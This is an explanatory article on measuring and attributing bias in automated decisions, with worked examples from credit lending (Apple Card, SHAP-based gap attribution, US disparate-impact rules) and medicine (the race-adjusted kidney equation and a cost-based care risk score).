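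The data must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, with suitable statistical properties for the groups on whom the system will be used. Developers have to consider where the data came from and what they assume the data measure. Considering that assumption could have made Amsterdam examine what "worth investigating" meant. But Article 10 does not set a measure of fairness or an acceptable gap, so developers would still have to choose between wrong flags per applicant and wrong flags per flag.

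A developer cannot check for bias against a group without knowing who belongs to it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, moved the rule on using sensitive data for such checks from Article 10 to a new Article 4a. The article lets developers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic data, would not work, and they must secure the sensitive data, keep it from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias. It also extends the permission, but not the duty, to organisations that use high-risk systems and to developers and users of other AI systems.

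The permission already applies so that developers can prepare, but the amendment postponed the duty under Article 10. The start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and to 2 August 2028 for those that count as high-risk because they are part of regulated products. Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

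## Lending: which features produce the gap between groups?

In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that Apple's new credit card had given him a limit 20 times as high as his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Customer service could not explain the difference. A co-founder of Apple then reported a similar gap between his limit and his wife's. New York's financial regulator began to investigate whether Goldman Sachs, the bank that made the lending decisions, was discriminating against women.

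The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) found no violation of fair lending law. The regulator ran a regression on nearly 400,000 New York applications and concluded that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. When the regulator asked about the people who had complained, the bank could name the factors behind each decision, such as credit score, debts, income and missed payments, but it had not given these reasons to its customers. Lenders had to explain a refusal, but not the size of a credit limit. The spouses typically had different credit scores, sometimes because only one of them was named on the mortgage, but many of the couples believed that sharing their finances entitled them to equal terms.

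The regression compared women with men who had similar credit records, and the bank's reasons explained individual decisions. Neither shows which features would make women's limits lower than men's on average. If women had thinner credit records because the family mortgage was usually in the husband's name, the regression would count the resulting gap as explained by credit records. The regulator noted that women in the United States still generally qualify for less credit than white men, and at a higher cost.

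Tracing a gap between groups to particular features requires a separate calculation, which nobody published for Amsterdam's Smart Check either. The importance scores that developers normally use are a poor substitute for that calculation.

### An important feature that produces no gap

Suppose a lender scores applicants with this formula:

score = 3 × income + 1 × area

Income is either 0 or 10, equally often in both groups. Area is 0 for everyone in group A and 2 for everyone in group B, and the groups are the same size.

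In a linear model like this one, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between the person's value and the average. The average income is 5, so the SHAP value of income is 3 × (10 − 5) = 15 for half the applicants and −15 for the rest. The average area is 1, so the SHAP value of area is −1 in group A and +1 in group B.

| | Average size of SHAP value | Average SHAP value in group A | Average SHAP value in group B | Difference (B − A) |
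|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Area | 1 | −1 | +1 | 2 |
| Both | | −1 | +1 | 2 |

Area produces the entire gap between the groups' average scores, which are 15 in group A and 17 in group B. Income separates rich applicants from poor ones to the same extent within each group. Yet the usual bar chart of feature importance would show income as 15 times more important than area.

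A gap in average scores also does not always lead to a gap in decisions. Suppose half the applicants in group A score 0 and half score 30, while half of those in group B score 2 and half score 32. If the lender accepts everyone with at least 15 points, it accepts half of each group. If it requires 31 points, it accepts half of group B and nobody from group A. Anyone explaining a gap therefore has to specify whether it is in average scores or in acceptance rates at a particular cutoff.

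### Dividing the gap among the features

The last column of the table is already one method of attributing a gap. SHAP's *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness*, a tutorial by Scott Lundberg for the software that calculates SHAP values, recommends subtracting one group's average SHAP value from the other's for each feature:

share of the gap = average SHAP value in group B − average SHAP value in group A

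The SHAP values have to keep their signs, unlike in the bar chart. The shares must add up to the gap because each person's SHAP values add up to the difference between their score and the overall average. Averaging over each group gives that group's average score minus the overall average, which cancels out when one group's result is subtracted from the other's. For a linear model, the result is the same sum of weights times group differences as for the Austrian formula, but this method also works for models without weights.

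Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for Fair Machine Learning*, apply the Shapley value to the gap itself, so that the features are dividing up the gap instead of one person's prediction. The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose some of the features and keep everyone's real values for them. Fill in the other features with values drawn at random from the whole dataset.
2. Run the model and measure the gap between the groups.
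3. Repeat this for every combination of features.
4. For each feature, find how much the gap changes when its real values replace the random ones, and average this over every order in which the features could be added.

When every feature is random, the two groups have the same inputs on average and the gap is zero. When every feature is real, the gap is the actual one. Write G(income) for the gap when only the incomes are real. If income comes first and area second, their contributions are

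[G(income) − 0] + [actual gap − G(income)] = actual gap

The middle term cancels whatever its size, and the same happens in every other order and with any number of features, so the averages must also add up to the actual gap.

This approach gives the same shares of a gap in average predictions as Lundberg's subtraction, as long as both fill in missing values the same way. Begley and colleagues extend the approach to gaps in errors, and to gaps among people who are alike in features that the analyst considers legitimate. The last version resembles the New York regulator's comparison of women and men with equivalent credit records.

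They tested the method on the Adult income data with sex as the protected attribute. The original model had a gap of 19.3 percentage points. When they retrained it so that sex no longer affected its output, the share for sex fell to zero, but the gap fell only to 18.4 points, and the two models agreed on more than 98% of the test cases. The shares for marital status and relationship (a person's position in the household) rose instead. Amsterdam ran into the same limit when it left out nationality, but here the shares show which features produced the remaining gap.

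The shares can also show how a correction works. When Begley and colleagues adjusted the model to remove the gap, the large shares for sex and relationship almost exactly offset those for marital status and the other features. A reader who looked only at the share for sex might have thought the corrected model was the biased one. In their comparison of several correction methods, reducing the gap from 10 percentage points to half a point lowered accuracy only from about 84.7% to about 83%.

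### Features that act together

Some gaps come from a combination of features. Ghosh, Basu and Meel (2022), in *How Biased are Your Features?*, give such combinations their own shares, which they call fairness influence functions. Their method starts from the variance of a yes-or-no decision, which measures how much the decision varies from person to person. If a group's approval rate is p, the variance is p × (1 − p), so

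approval rate = variance ÷ refusal rate

A gap between two approval rates is therefore a difference between two rescaled variances. Ghosh and colleagues divide the gap among single features and combinations of features, using existing statistical methods for dividing a variance.

The example is an invented health insurer that decides on applicants by fitness and income, each measured on a scale from roughly 0 to 1. People with a fitness of at least 0.61 need an income of at least 0.29, and everyone else needs at least 0.69. Younger applicants are generally fitter than older ones but have lower incomes. In a second version, the insurer lowers the income requirement for less fit people from 0.69 to 0.55.

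| | Original rule | Lower income requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate, younger people | 69.5% | 70.7% |
| Approval rate, older people | 16.5% | 70.6% |
| Share of fitness, in points | 35.5 | 32.2 |
| Share of income | 9.8 | −38.8 |
| Share of the two together | 5.5 | 7.0 |
| Sum of the shares | about 51 | 0.4 |
| Actual gap | 53.0 | 0.1 |

The software estimates the shares, so their sums differ slightly from the actual gaps. The second column shows that a rule can keep fitness, a feature that disadvantages older people, and still approve both groups at the same rate by giving more weight to a feature that favours older people.

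But two methods can both account for the whole gap and still attribute it to different features. Suppose the earlier lender requires 31 points, so it accepts half of group B and nobody from group A. Begley and colleagues' calculation assigns all 50 percentage points to area, because the two groups have identical incomes. Ghosh and colleagues' calculation would assign all 50 to income, because it divides up the variation within each group, and within group B only income separates the people the lender accepts from those it refuses.

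Both sets of shares add up to 50, so a correct total doesn't show that an analyst has found the right feature. Area better explains why the two groups fare differently. The variance method shows what decides the result within each group, and a reader who sees only a chart labelled "contributions to bias" could easily confuse that with what produces the gap between groups.

In *Fair Feature Importance Scores for Interpreting Decision Trees*, Little, Lina and Allen (2024) take a simpler approach to models made of decision trees. They measure how much each question in a tree changes the difference between the groups' predictions, and attribute that change to the feature the question is about. A positive score means the feature narrowed the difference. They then rescale the scores so that their absolute values add up to 1. The rescaled scores are useful for ranking features but no longer show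 how many points of the gap each feature accounts for.

### Who gains when a feature loses influence

A feature's share of the gap can be large by chance, especially when one group is small. Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026), in *Shapley meets Rawls*, add a statistical test of whether a feature's contribution differs between groups by more than chance would explain. They first calculate each feature's contribution to the outcome separately for women and men, then subtract one from the other.

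Reporting a feature's effect on each group separately shows who would gain or lose if the lender reduced that feature's influence. Suppose income raises the acceptance rate by 10 points for men and 4 points for women. Its share of the gap is 6 points, but removing its influence would lower both groups' acceptance rates. If marital status raises men's rate by 3 points and lowers women's by 3, its share is also 6 points, but removing its influence would raise women's rate. A chart that shows only each feature's share of the gap would not distinguish these two cases.

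In most of the calculations that Amri-Jouidel and colleagues tried on the Adult data, age and weekly hours penalized women, while marital status penalized men. Begley and colleagues had found that marital status was a major contributor to the gap between women and men in the same data, where men receive the more favourable predictions. The two studies used different models and calculations, so neither is necessarily wrong. But a lender that relied on Begley and colleagues' result would focus on marital status, which worked in the opposite direction in most of the other study's calculations.

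### What a share says about cause

Lundberg's tutorial tests gap attribution on simulated borrowers, so the cause of every gap is known. The women and men are equally likely to default. The model's inputs are their job history, reported income, credit enquiries and late payments.

In one simulation, women earn as much as men, but their reported incomes are up to $30,000 too low. The model predicts a higher risk for women, and the shares correctly point to reported income. But they would also point to income if women really did earn less, so, as the SHAP tutorial says, the shares alone cannot distinguish the two cases. In the first case, a lender could correct its records, which would make the model fairer and more accurate. In the second, it would have to decide how far a real difference in earnings justifies different treatment.

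Faulty labels are even harder to recognise. In another simulation, the records show that 30% of women and 40% of men defaulted, although the true rates are equal. At first the model's predictions show no gap, because none of the four features carries information about sex. The tutorial then adds a score for purchases from a fictional "Brand X", which tends to be higher for women. The model now predicts a lower risk for women, and the gap is attributed to the purchase score. The purchase data are correct, but the model has used them to learn the error in the default labels.

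To separate the two kinds of fault, the tutorial suggests training a second model, used only for analysis, that also receives sex as an input. In the simulation, the purchase score's share of the gap then moves to sex, while a share caused by errors in women's job histories does not move. This works because the simulated women and men have the same true risk. With real borrowers, the share for sex could also reflect a real difference in risk that the other features don't measure, and an analyst would need better outcome records to tell.

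The shares also can't show whether a feature is a fair basis for lending. In the first example, the formula, the scores and the 2-point share would be the same whether area predicts job losses that make repayment harder or serves mainly as a proxy for ethnic origin. To judge whether the lender should use area, one would need to know how well it predicts repayment within each group and why the groups live in different places.

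### When features carry the same information

Real credit data contain many features that overlap, such as late payments after 30, 60 and 90 days. Suppose the first lender also records the applicant's local branch, and that its number always matches the area number. These three formulas give every applicant the same score:

| Formula | Area's share of the gap | Branch's share |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × income + 1 × area | 2 | 0 |
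| 3 × income + 0.5 × area + 0.5 × branch | 1 | 1 |
| 3 × income + 1 × branch | 0 | 2 |

No applicant could tell the three formulas apart, but critics would blame area in the first and the branch in the third. Only the combined share of 2 points is the same in all three. Calculating shares for groups of related features is therefore safer, just as the journalists in Rotterdam changed all the language features at once.

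Part of the trouble comes from how the methods fill in missing values. If the software draws the branch at random, it creates applicants whose area and branch don't match. It could instead draw only branches that fit the person's area, which Begley and colleagues consider more natural. All three formulas would then give area and branch 1 point each. But this approach can attribute part of the gap to a feature that the formula ignores. Random draws show how the formula uses its inputs, while matched draws show which information is associated with the gap.

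Papanikou, Pla Karidi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explanations as Bias Detectors* that the method of averaging local explanations can enlarge or smooth out differences between groups. In the first example, averaging absolute values would give area a score of 1 in both groups, so the difference between them would disappear.

### When averages hide a subgroup

An average over all women can hide opposite effects on different women. In one of Lundberg's simulations, one error raises women's predicted risk through their job histories and another lowers it through the faulty default records. The errors roughly cancel, so women and men have the same average risk. The shares reveal both errors, but they are still averages. Women who never shop at Brand X are affected only by the first error, so they receive worse credit scores than they should.

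The usual ranking by average SHAP size has the same weakness, so Okeson and colleagues suggest also looking at a feature's range, the distance between its highest and lowest SHAP values. A feature that strongly affects a few people has a wide range even if its average is low. The range can help an analyst choose which features to examine, but it doesn't show whether those few people belong to a protected group.

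Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes a test in which the analyst trains a second model to predict each person's group from only the SHAP values of their original prediction. If the second model does better than chance, the original model is relying on different features, or using them differently, for the two groups. Because the test doesn't depend on averages, it can detect unequal treatment that cancels out in the overall results.

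The test is hard to pass, however. In the first example it would identify everyone's group correctly, because the SHAP value of area is −1 in one group and +1 in the other, and it would do so even if area were an excellent and legitimate predictor of repayment. Ferrara treats any dependence on group membership, direct or indirect, as a failure of equal treatment. Few lenders with useful features could meet that standard. Ferrara also cautions that estimates for small subgroups, such as older women from one minority, vary so much by chance that an audit can raise false alarms.

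### Tests on credit models

The most extensive test on real lending data is in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023), by the research organisation FinRegLab and researchers at Stanford. The researchers asked seven technology companies to explain the same set of credit models, and also ran several free tools themselves. They trained the models on a representative sample of US consumers' credit records from 2009 to 2017. The models ranged from a logistic regression to a neural network with hundreds of features.

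Nobody knew the true causes of the gaps between groups in these data, so the researchers tested the tools indirectly. They gave the groups the same distribution of the features a tool had identified, then checked how much the gap shrank. They also changed those features in the applicants' favour and compared the effect with that of changing randomly chosen features, or features closely correlated with the ones the tool had picked.

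Some tools did well, and a few features accounted for a large part of the gap. Other tools did no better than a random choice, so a lender that buys such a tool needs evidence that it works on the lender's own kind of model. The same tests could provide that evidence, because they don't require knowing the true causes.

The researchers also measured how much the tools agreed on the reasons for refusing individual applicants. Each tool named four features per applicant, and the next table gives the average number that two tools had in common. Explaining a refusal is a different task from explaining a gap between groups, but both require a tool to choose among overlapping features.

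| | Logistic regression | Complex models |
|---|---|---|
| All tools | 1.76 | 0.74 |
| Tools based on SHAP | 2.40 | 1.29 |
| Tools based on LIME | 1.14 | 0.31 |
| All tools, after grouping features by type of credit product | 3.33 | 3.51 |

For the complex models, two tools typically agreed on fewer than one feature in four. Most of the disagreement disappeared once the researchers grouped related features into a single reason, such as all those about mortgages. Some of that improvement arises because two tools are more likely to match by chance when there are fewer categories. But it also fits the example of area and branch, where the disagreement was between features that measured the same thing.

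Finding the features behind a gap was not enough to close it. Lenders have traditionally dropped or altered the features that contribute most to the gap. When Blattner and colleagues dropped the few features that the companies recommended, fairness did not improve significantly and the models became significantly less accurate. With hundreds of related features, a model can recover much of the lost information from those that remain. Methods that searched for a fairer model during training did better and offered lenders a range of compromises between accuracy and equality. The researchers think this is because such methods account for many features at once.

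The models in the study were simpler than those lenders use, and the data provider had masked the feature descriptions. A lender's staff might have chosen better features to drop, because they would have known what each one meant.

A small experiment shows that a feature can have low average importance even when a model's predictions differ widely between the groups it defines. *FairLint-DL* (Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari, 2026) presents a tool that trains a neural network on a dataset and checks it for bias before the developer builds a model. On the Adult data, the average size of the SHAP value was 0.010 for race, compared with 0.891 for years of education and 0.690 for age. But the network predicted a high income for one racial group only 56% as often as for the other (a selection-rate ratio of 0.564). In US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination.

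Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari suggest that race affected the predictions through correlated features. That is plausible, but they did not divide the gap among the features, so the result shows that a gap can exist but not which features produced it. The figure of 0.564 is also rough, because it comes from 500 test cases, with few people in the smaller racial groups, and because the tool divides people into two groups although the data list five races. The network is a stand-in for a lender's own model, which might behave differently.

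All these tests require the real model and suitable data. A model's owner can produce an explanation that makes an unfair model look fair, and Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, conclude that explanations added after training cannot certify fairness. Outsiders therefore need independent access to check an owner's claims. New York's regulator had such access to Goldman Sachs's data, but the couples who complained did not.

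### Direct use and outcome gaps in US credit law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits American lenders from discriminating by race, sex and several other characteristics. Lenders generally can't use these characteristics directly, so they can't have a model adjust an applicant's score based on sex, even if the adjustment would narrow a gap, as it did in the test on young Austrian job seekers.

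Outcome gaps used to fall under a second doctrine, disparate impact, under which a gap alone did not make a practice unlawful. Blattner and colleagues describe the doctrine's three steps as of 2023. The person or agency bringing a case first had to show that a practice caused disproportionate harm to a protected group. The lender could reply that the practice served a legitimate business need, such as predicting default. The person or agency could still win by showing that a different practice would reasonably meet the same need with less harm.

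Gap attribution fits this procedure well because it can identify the features the lender has to justify and suggest where to look for a less harmful model. The FinRegLab and Stanford results indicate that the search should cover whole models, since dropping one or two features achieved little.

The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a rule on 22 April 2026 that removes disparate impact from its regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, effective from 21 July, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* (2026), a critical account by a consumer-law organisation, dates the old wording, known as the "effects test", to 1977. It links the change to an executive order of April 2025 that told agencies to eliminate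 disparate impact from their rules and enforcement. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) says that most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it.

Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) notes that, before the rule took effect, the bureau had already stopped using disparate impact to supervise lenders and was looking instead for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. On this reading of the Act, a lender whose model did not use sex would not break the law just because the model produced an 18-point gap, like the one that remained in Begley and colleagues' experiment. The lender would not have to justify the features behind the gap or look for a fairer model.

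Greenberg Traurig points out that courts may not accept that reading. When Blattner and colleagues wrote in 2023, lower courts had recognised disparate impact under the Act for decades, but the Supreme Court had never ruled on it. The Court did confirm in 2015 that the doctrine applies under the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans. A mortgage lender could therefore still have to defend an outcome gap that the bureau would ignore in credit card lending.

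## Medicine: a visible race multiplier and a hidden fault in the label

American lenders generally can't adjust a credit score for an applicant's race, but for about two decades American laboratories openly adjusted kidney test results for patients' race. The published 2009 version of the formula multiplied Black patients' results by 1.159. Hospitals also used a risk score to choose patients for extra care. The model behind it didn't use race as an input, but Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same score because the model's label was the cost of care rather than health.

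### One blood test, two results

The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) measures how fast the kidneys filter blood, in millilitres per minute for a body of standard size. It is hard to measure directly, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product that comes mainly from muscle and builds up in the blood when the kidneys are weak. For a man with a creatinine level above 0.9 milligrams per decilitre, the 2009 equation is:

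estimated GFR = 141 × (creatinine ÷ 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.159 (if Black)

For a 50-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.6, the formula divides the level by 0.9 to get 4, then raises 4 to the power of −1.209, which gives about 0.187. The age term is about 0.704, so his estimated GFR is 141 × 0.187 × 0.704, or 18.6. If he is Black, the formula multiplies this by 1.159 and the result is 21.5.

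The difference matters because American patients can start to build up waiting time for a kidney transplant once their GFR falls to 20. The man's waiting time would already have started if he were not Black. Instead, he would have to wait until his creatinine reached about 3.8, compared with 3.4 for a non-Black man of his age.

How long that takes depends on how fast his kidneys are failing. His estimate before the multiplier would have to fall to 17.3 for the official result to reach 20. The multiplier would delay him by about 16 months if his estimate fell by 2 points a year, and by almost three years if it fell by 1 point. Patients could also qualify by starting dialysis, so the delay mattered most to people whose doctors had found the disease early.

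A multiplier above 1 made it harder to qualify for a transplant, but it could also help a patient get a drug that is unsafe for people with a low GFR. As with the Austrian deduction for women, the harm depended on which threshold the person was near. Someone who doesn't know how doctors use the GFR estimate might mistake the multiplier for a bonus.

### Where the multiplier came from

Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026), in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, trace the race term to an equation published in 1999, which came to raise Black patients' results by 21%. The equation's developers justified the term by saying that Black people have more muscle on average, and therefore more creatinine in their blood even with equally healthy kidneys. Obayemi and colleagues call the claim about muscle a misconception without evidence.

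The statistical case for a race term was stronger than the biological one. The 2009 equation is a regression fitted to pooled data from ten studies of 8,254 people with directly measured GFR, almost a third of them Black. The 1.159 is its weight for race. In those studies, Black participants had a higher measured GFR on average than other participants with the same creatinine, age and sex.

The regression could not show why. Race is a social category, and muscle mass varies widely within any racial group, but the multiplier gave a thin Black man the same increase as a muscular one. The formula also classified every patient as either Black or not Black.

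In 2020 two national kidney organisations set up a task force to review the use of race in estimating kidney function. Obayemi and colleagues describe a dispute in which some people saw removing race as an unscientific concession to campaigners for racial justice, while others thought it was unscientific to use a yes-or-no race category that ignored ancestry and social circumstances. In 2021 the task force recommended an equation without race.

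### Who gained and who lost accuracy

The 2021 equation is a new regression on the same pooled data, without race as a feature. It gives the 50-year-old man an estimate of 19.7 whatever his race, down from 21.5 if he is Black and up from 18.6 if he is not, so he qualifies for the transplant list.

Its developers compared the estimates from several versions with direct measurements of kidney function in 4,050 other people, 579 of them Black. The table gives the median error, where a plus sign means the equation made kidneys look healthier than they were.

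| Equation | Black participants | Other participants | Difference between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race | +3.7 | +0.5 | 3.2 |
| 2009, with the multiplier deleted | −7.1 | +0.5 | 7.6 |
| 2021, creatinine only | −3.6 | +3.9 | 7.6 |
| 2021, creatinine and cystatin C | −0.1 | +2.9 | 3.0 |

Removing race more than doubled the difference in errors between the groups. When the multiplier was deleted, the whole increase came from a change in Black patients' errors, while refitting the equation changed both groups' errors. An equation without race gives the same estimate to any two people with the same creatinine, age and sex, so if Black people in the data have a higher GFR at the same creatinine level, their average error must differ from everyone else's.

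The developers also varied the proportion of Black participants in the training data from 0 to 100%. This changed the size of each group's error but not the difference between the groups, so a more balanced dataset would not have solved the problem. Adding a measurement of cystatin C, a protein that laboratories can test for in the same blood sample, brought the difference back to about its 2009 level without using race. The cystatin C test was not yet widely used in 2021.

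By another measure, the 2021 creatinine equation slightly improved estimates for Black patients. The share within 30% of the true value rose from 85.1% to 87.2%, while for everyone else it fell from 89.5% to 86.5%.

The developers estimated that the new equation would classify about 600,000 more Black adults in the United States as having chronic kidney disease, and about 3.1 million fewer adults of other races. Black patients might get treatment earlier, but they might also get an unnecessary diagnosis or miss out on a useful drug. Patients of other races might get a diagnosis too late, or a drug that is unsafe for weak kidneys.

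The test provides little evidence about accuracy near the transplant threshold, because only 14 of the 579 Black participants had a measured GFR below 30. For transplants, the more harmful mistake is to overestimate the function of failing kidneys, and the 2021 equation gives every Black patient near the threshold a lower estimate than before. That is a good reason to prefer the 2021 equation for this purpose, even though its average errors differ more between the groups.

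### Giving back lost waiting time

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which runs the American transplant system, required hospitals to use the equation without race from July 2022. This change did not help Black patients whose waiting time had already started late. HRSA's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations*, a government guide for patients and hospitals, describes a second policy, in effect since 5 January 2023. It required hospitals to check their waiting lists for Black candidates whom the old formula had disadvantaged and to backdate those candidates' waiting times.

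HealthDay (2026) reports on a study of this policy that covered 181,314 transplant candidates, 31% of them Black. By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had received a credit, and the median credit was 1.7 years. The policy was associated with an immediate rise of 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings of Black candidates. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) adds that 7,484 of those who received credit got a kidney during the study.

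Donated kidneys are scarce, so moving some people up the list could have prevented others from getting a transplant. If the number of kidneys had stayed the same, the gain for Black candidates would have meant about 2.4 fewer transplants per 1,000 listings for everyone else. The researchers found a rise of 0.6, which was not statistically significant. But the overall transplant rate was increasing at the time, which could have hidden a small loss to other candidates.

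Because the multiplier was visible, the correction was easy to calculate. A hospital could divide a Black patient's old result of 22 by 1.159, get 19 and see that the patient should have qualified. Finding the old results was harder. At the Chicago centre that Obayemi and colleagues studied, only 109 of the 274 candidates for a credit received one, averaging 2.7 years. Another 104 had no suitable laboratory result on file, and others had died, left the list or already received a kidney.

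Nationally, fewer than one in three Black candidates received a credit. Rohan Khazanchi, who led the national study, told the Inquirer that some patients had no diagnosis until their kidneys failed, and that some hospitals may have lacked the resources to search old records.

### A risk score without race

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial model that helped hospitals choose patients for a care programme. The programme offered dedicated nurses and extra appointments to people with complex health problems. By industry estimates, American health organisations applied such models to about 200 million people a year.

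The researchers had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The model used the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not race. Its label was the total cost of a patient's care in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they were above the 97th percentile of risk, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

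At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. At the same score, Black patients also had worse results than white patients for blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia.

The cause was a difference in spending. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for white patients. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, transport, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors could have reduced the care Black patients received. A model that predicts costs accurately will therefore rate patients who miss care as healthier than they are.

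### What the rise from 17.7% to 46.5% means

The study's best-known result is that removing the bias would raise the share of automatically selected patients who are Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. The abstract calls this the "percentage of Black patients receiving additional help", which sounds as if almost half of all Black patients would get into the programme.

The researchers calculated the higher figure with a simulation:

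1. Take a white patient just above the cutoff and a Black patient just below it.
2. If the white patient has fewer chronic conditions, give that place to the Black patient.
3. Repeat until the white and Black patients at the cutoff are equally ill.

About 3% of patients were above the cutoff, and 12% of the records belonged to Black patients. The simulation would therefore raise the selection rate for Black patients from about 4.5% to 11.7% and lower the rate for white patients from 2.8% to 1.8%.

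No real model could be expected to match this result, because the simulation used illnesses recorded in the year the score was meant to predict. When the researchers trained a model to predict chronic conditions from the previous year's data, 26.7% of the patients above its cutoff were Black. That figure is a better guide to what a hospital could achieve.

### Why the usual checks found nothing wrong

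Someone who inspected the cost model's weights would have found none for race. The other weights would probably have looked sensible, since people with more diagnoses and higher past costs tend to have higher costs later.

A reasonable weight can carry the bias. Suppose a hospital spends $2,000 a year per chronic condition on white patients and $1,600 per condition on Black patients. A model predicts that next year's cost will equal last year's, so its only weight is 1. A white patient with four conditions and a Black patient with five both get a score of $8,000. The prediction is right for both, and the weight is the same for everyone.

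Summaries of the data would not have revealed the problem either. The next table lists several checks on the hospital's records, with selection rates calculated from the study's figures.

| Check | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the records | 88% | 12% |
| Average label (annual cost) | $7,540 | $8,442 |
| Average risk score, as a percentile | 50 | 52 |
| Automatically selected | 2.8% | 4.5% |
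| Actual cost, top 5% of risk scores | $34,059 | $35,541 |
| Chronic conditions at the 97th percentile | 3.8 | 4.8 |

Counting patients by race can reveal a shortage of data, which is a common worry with medical images, but this hospital had almost 12,000 annual records for Black patients. Adding more records of the same kind would only have helped a model to learn the lower spending more precisely. (The manufacturer had trained its model on a separate national dataset, where the same reasoning applies.)

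The average label is even more misleading. Black patients had 58% more chronic conditions than white patients (an average of 1.90 against 1.20), but their costs were only 12% higher. A reader who saw only the costs might conclude that Black patients received more care. The outcome gap is misleading in the same way, because the model selected Black patients 1.6 times as often as white patients but should have selected them even more often given how ill they were.

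Testing the predictions against the label would also have cleared the model. Obermeyer and colleagues checked its calibration, which means asking whether people with the same score have the same average outcome in both groups:

average outcome (score, Black) = average outcome (score, white)

This was roughly true at every level of risk when the outcome was cost, but clearly false when the outcome was chronic conditions. The fault appeared only when the researchers replaced the label with a separate measure of need and compared the groups at the same score.

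In Rotterdam, the city's choice of whom to investigate skewed the labels. Here the mistake was using cost to measure need, so every recorded cost could still be correct. *The long road to fairer algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020), a commentary on the study, recommends drawing a diagram of causes and effects before building a model. If race affects access to care and access affects cost, the diagram shows why cost is a poor substitute for need.

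The separate measure, a count of recorded conditions, could also understate Black patients' needs, because people who rarely see a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses. If so, the true gap would be larger than the one the researchers found. The laboratory results make the finding more convincing because they don't depend on a diagnosis, although someone still has to order the test.

### Choosing a different label

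The manufacturer had some reason to predict costs, because the programme was partly meant to save money and sicker people usually cost more. But Obermeyer and colleagues point out that such programmes mainly prevent medical crises, and raise some other costs, such as primary care. The researchers used the hospital's data to train three new models that excluded race and differed only in the label. The table describes the patients above each model's 97th percentile.

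| Label | Black share of the group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions almost doubled the share of Black patients among those the model selected. The patients selected by the new model also accounted for more of the illness but less of the spending. A hospital that mainly wants to cut costs might therefore prefer the first model, but it would have to defend that aim openly.

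Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled in the programme, 19.2% were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among people with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had chosen the people with the most predicted illnesses at each score.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. A trial version that predicted a mixture of health and cost cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The researchers and the company planned to build on this in a later version.

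### Rules that look for race among the inputs

American regulation is better suited to finding a race multiplier than a faulty label. In May 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published a rule in the Federal Register (2024) on discrimination through tools that support decisions about patients. The rule, which CustomsMobile's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* reproduces as it stood in February 2026, requires hospitals and other covered organisations to make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and then to address the risk of discrimination.

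The 2009 kidney equation clearly falls under this duty. The cost model does too, but only because it uses age and sex, so a hospital could review it for those two inputs and never examine how it treats Black patients. The rule's general ban on discrimination has no such limit, but it doesn't require hospitals to compare the label with a separate measure of need. A court later struck down other parts of the rule, and HHS announced in June 2026 that it would not enforce them. According to LeadingAge, an association of care providers for older people, those parts concerned the definition of sex discrimination.

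Another change in 2026 makes a fault like the cost label harder to challenge. KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a new HHS rule under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bans racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. The department will no longer treat a policy's unequal effects as a basis for finding discrimination under that law. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has made a similar change in lending. The cost model did not use race, and nothing in the study suggests its makers meant to disadvantage Black patients, so its unequal effects were the main evidence against it.

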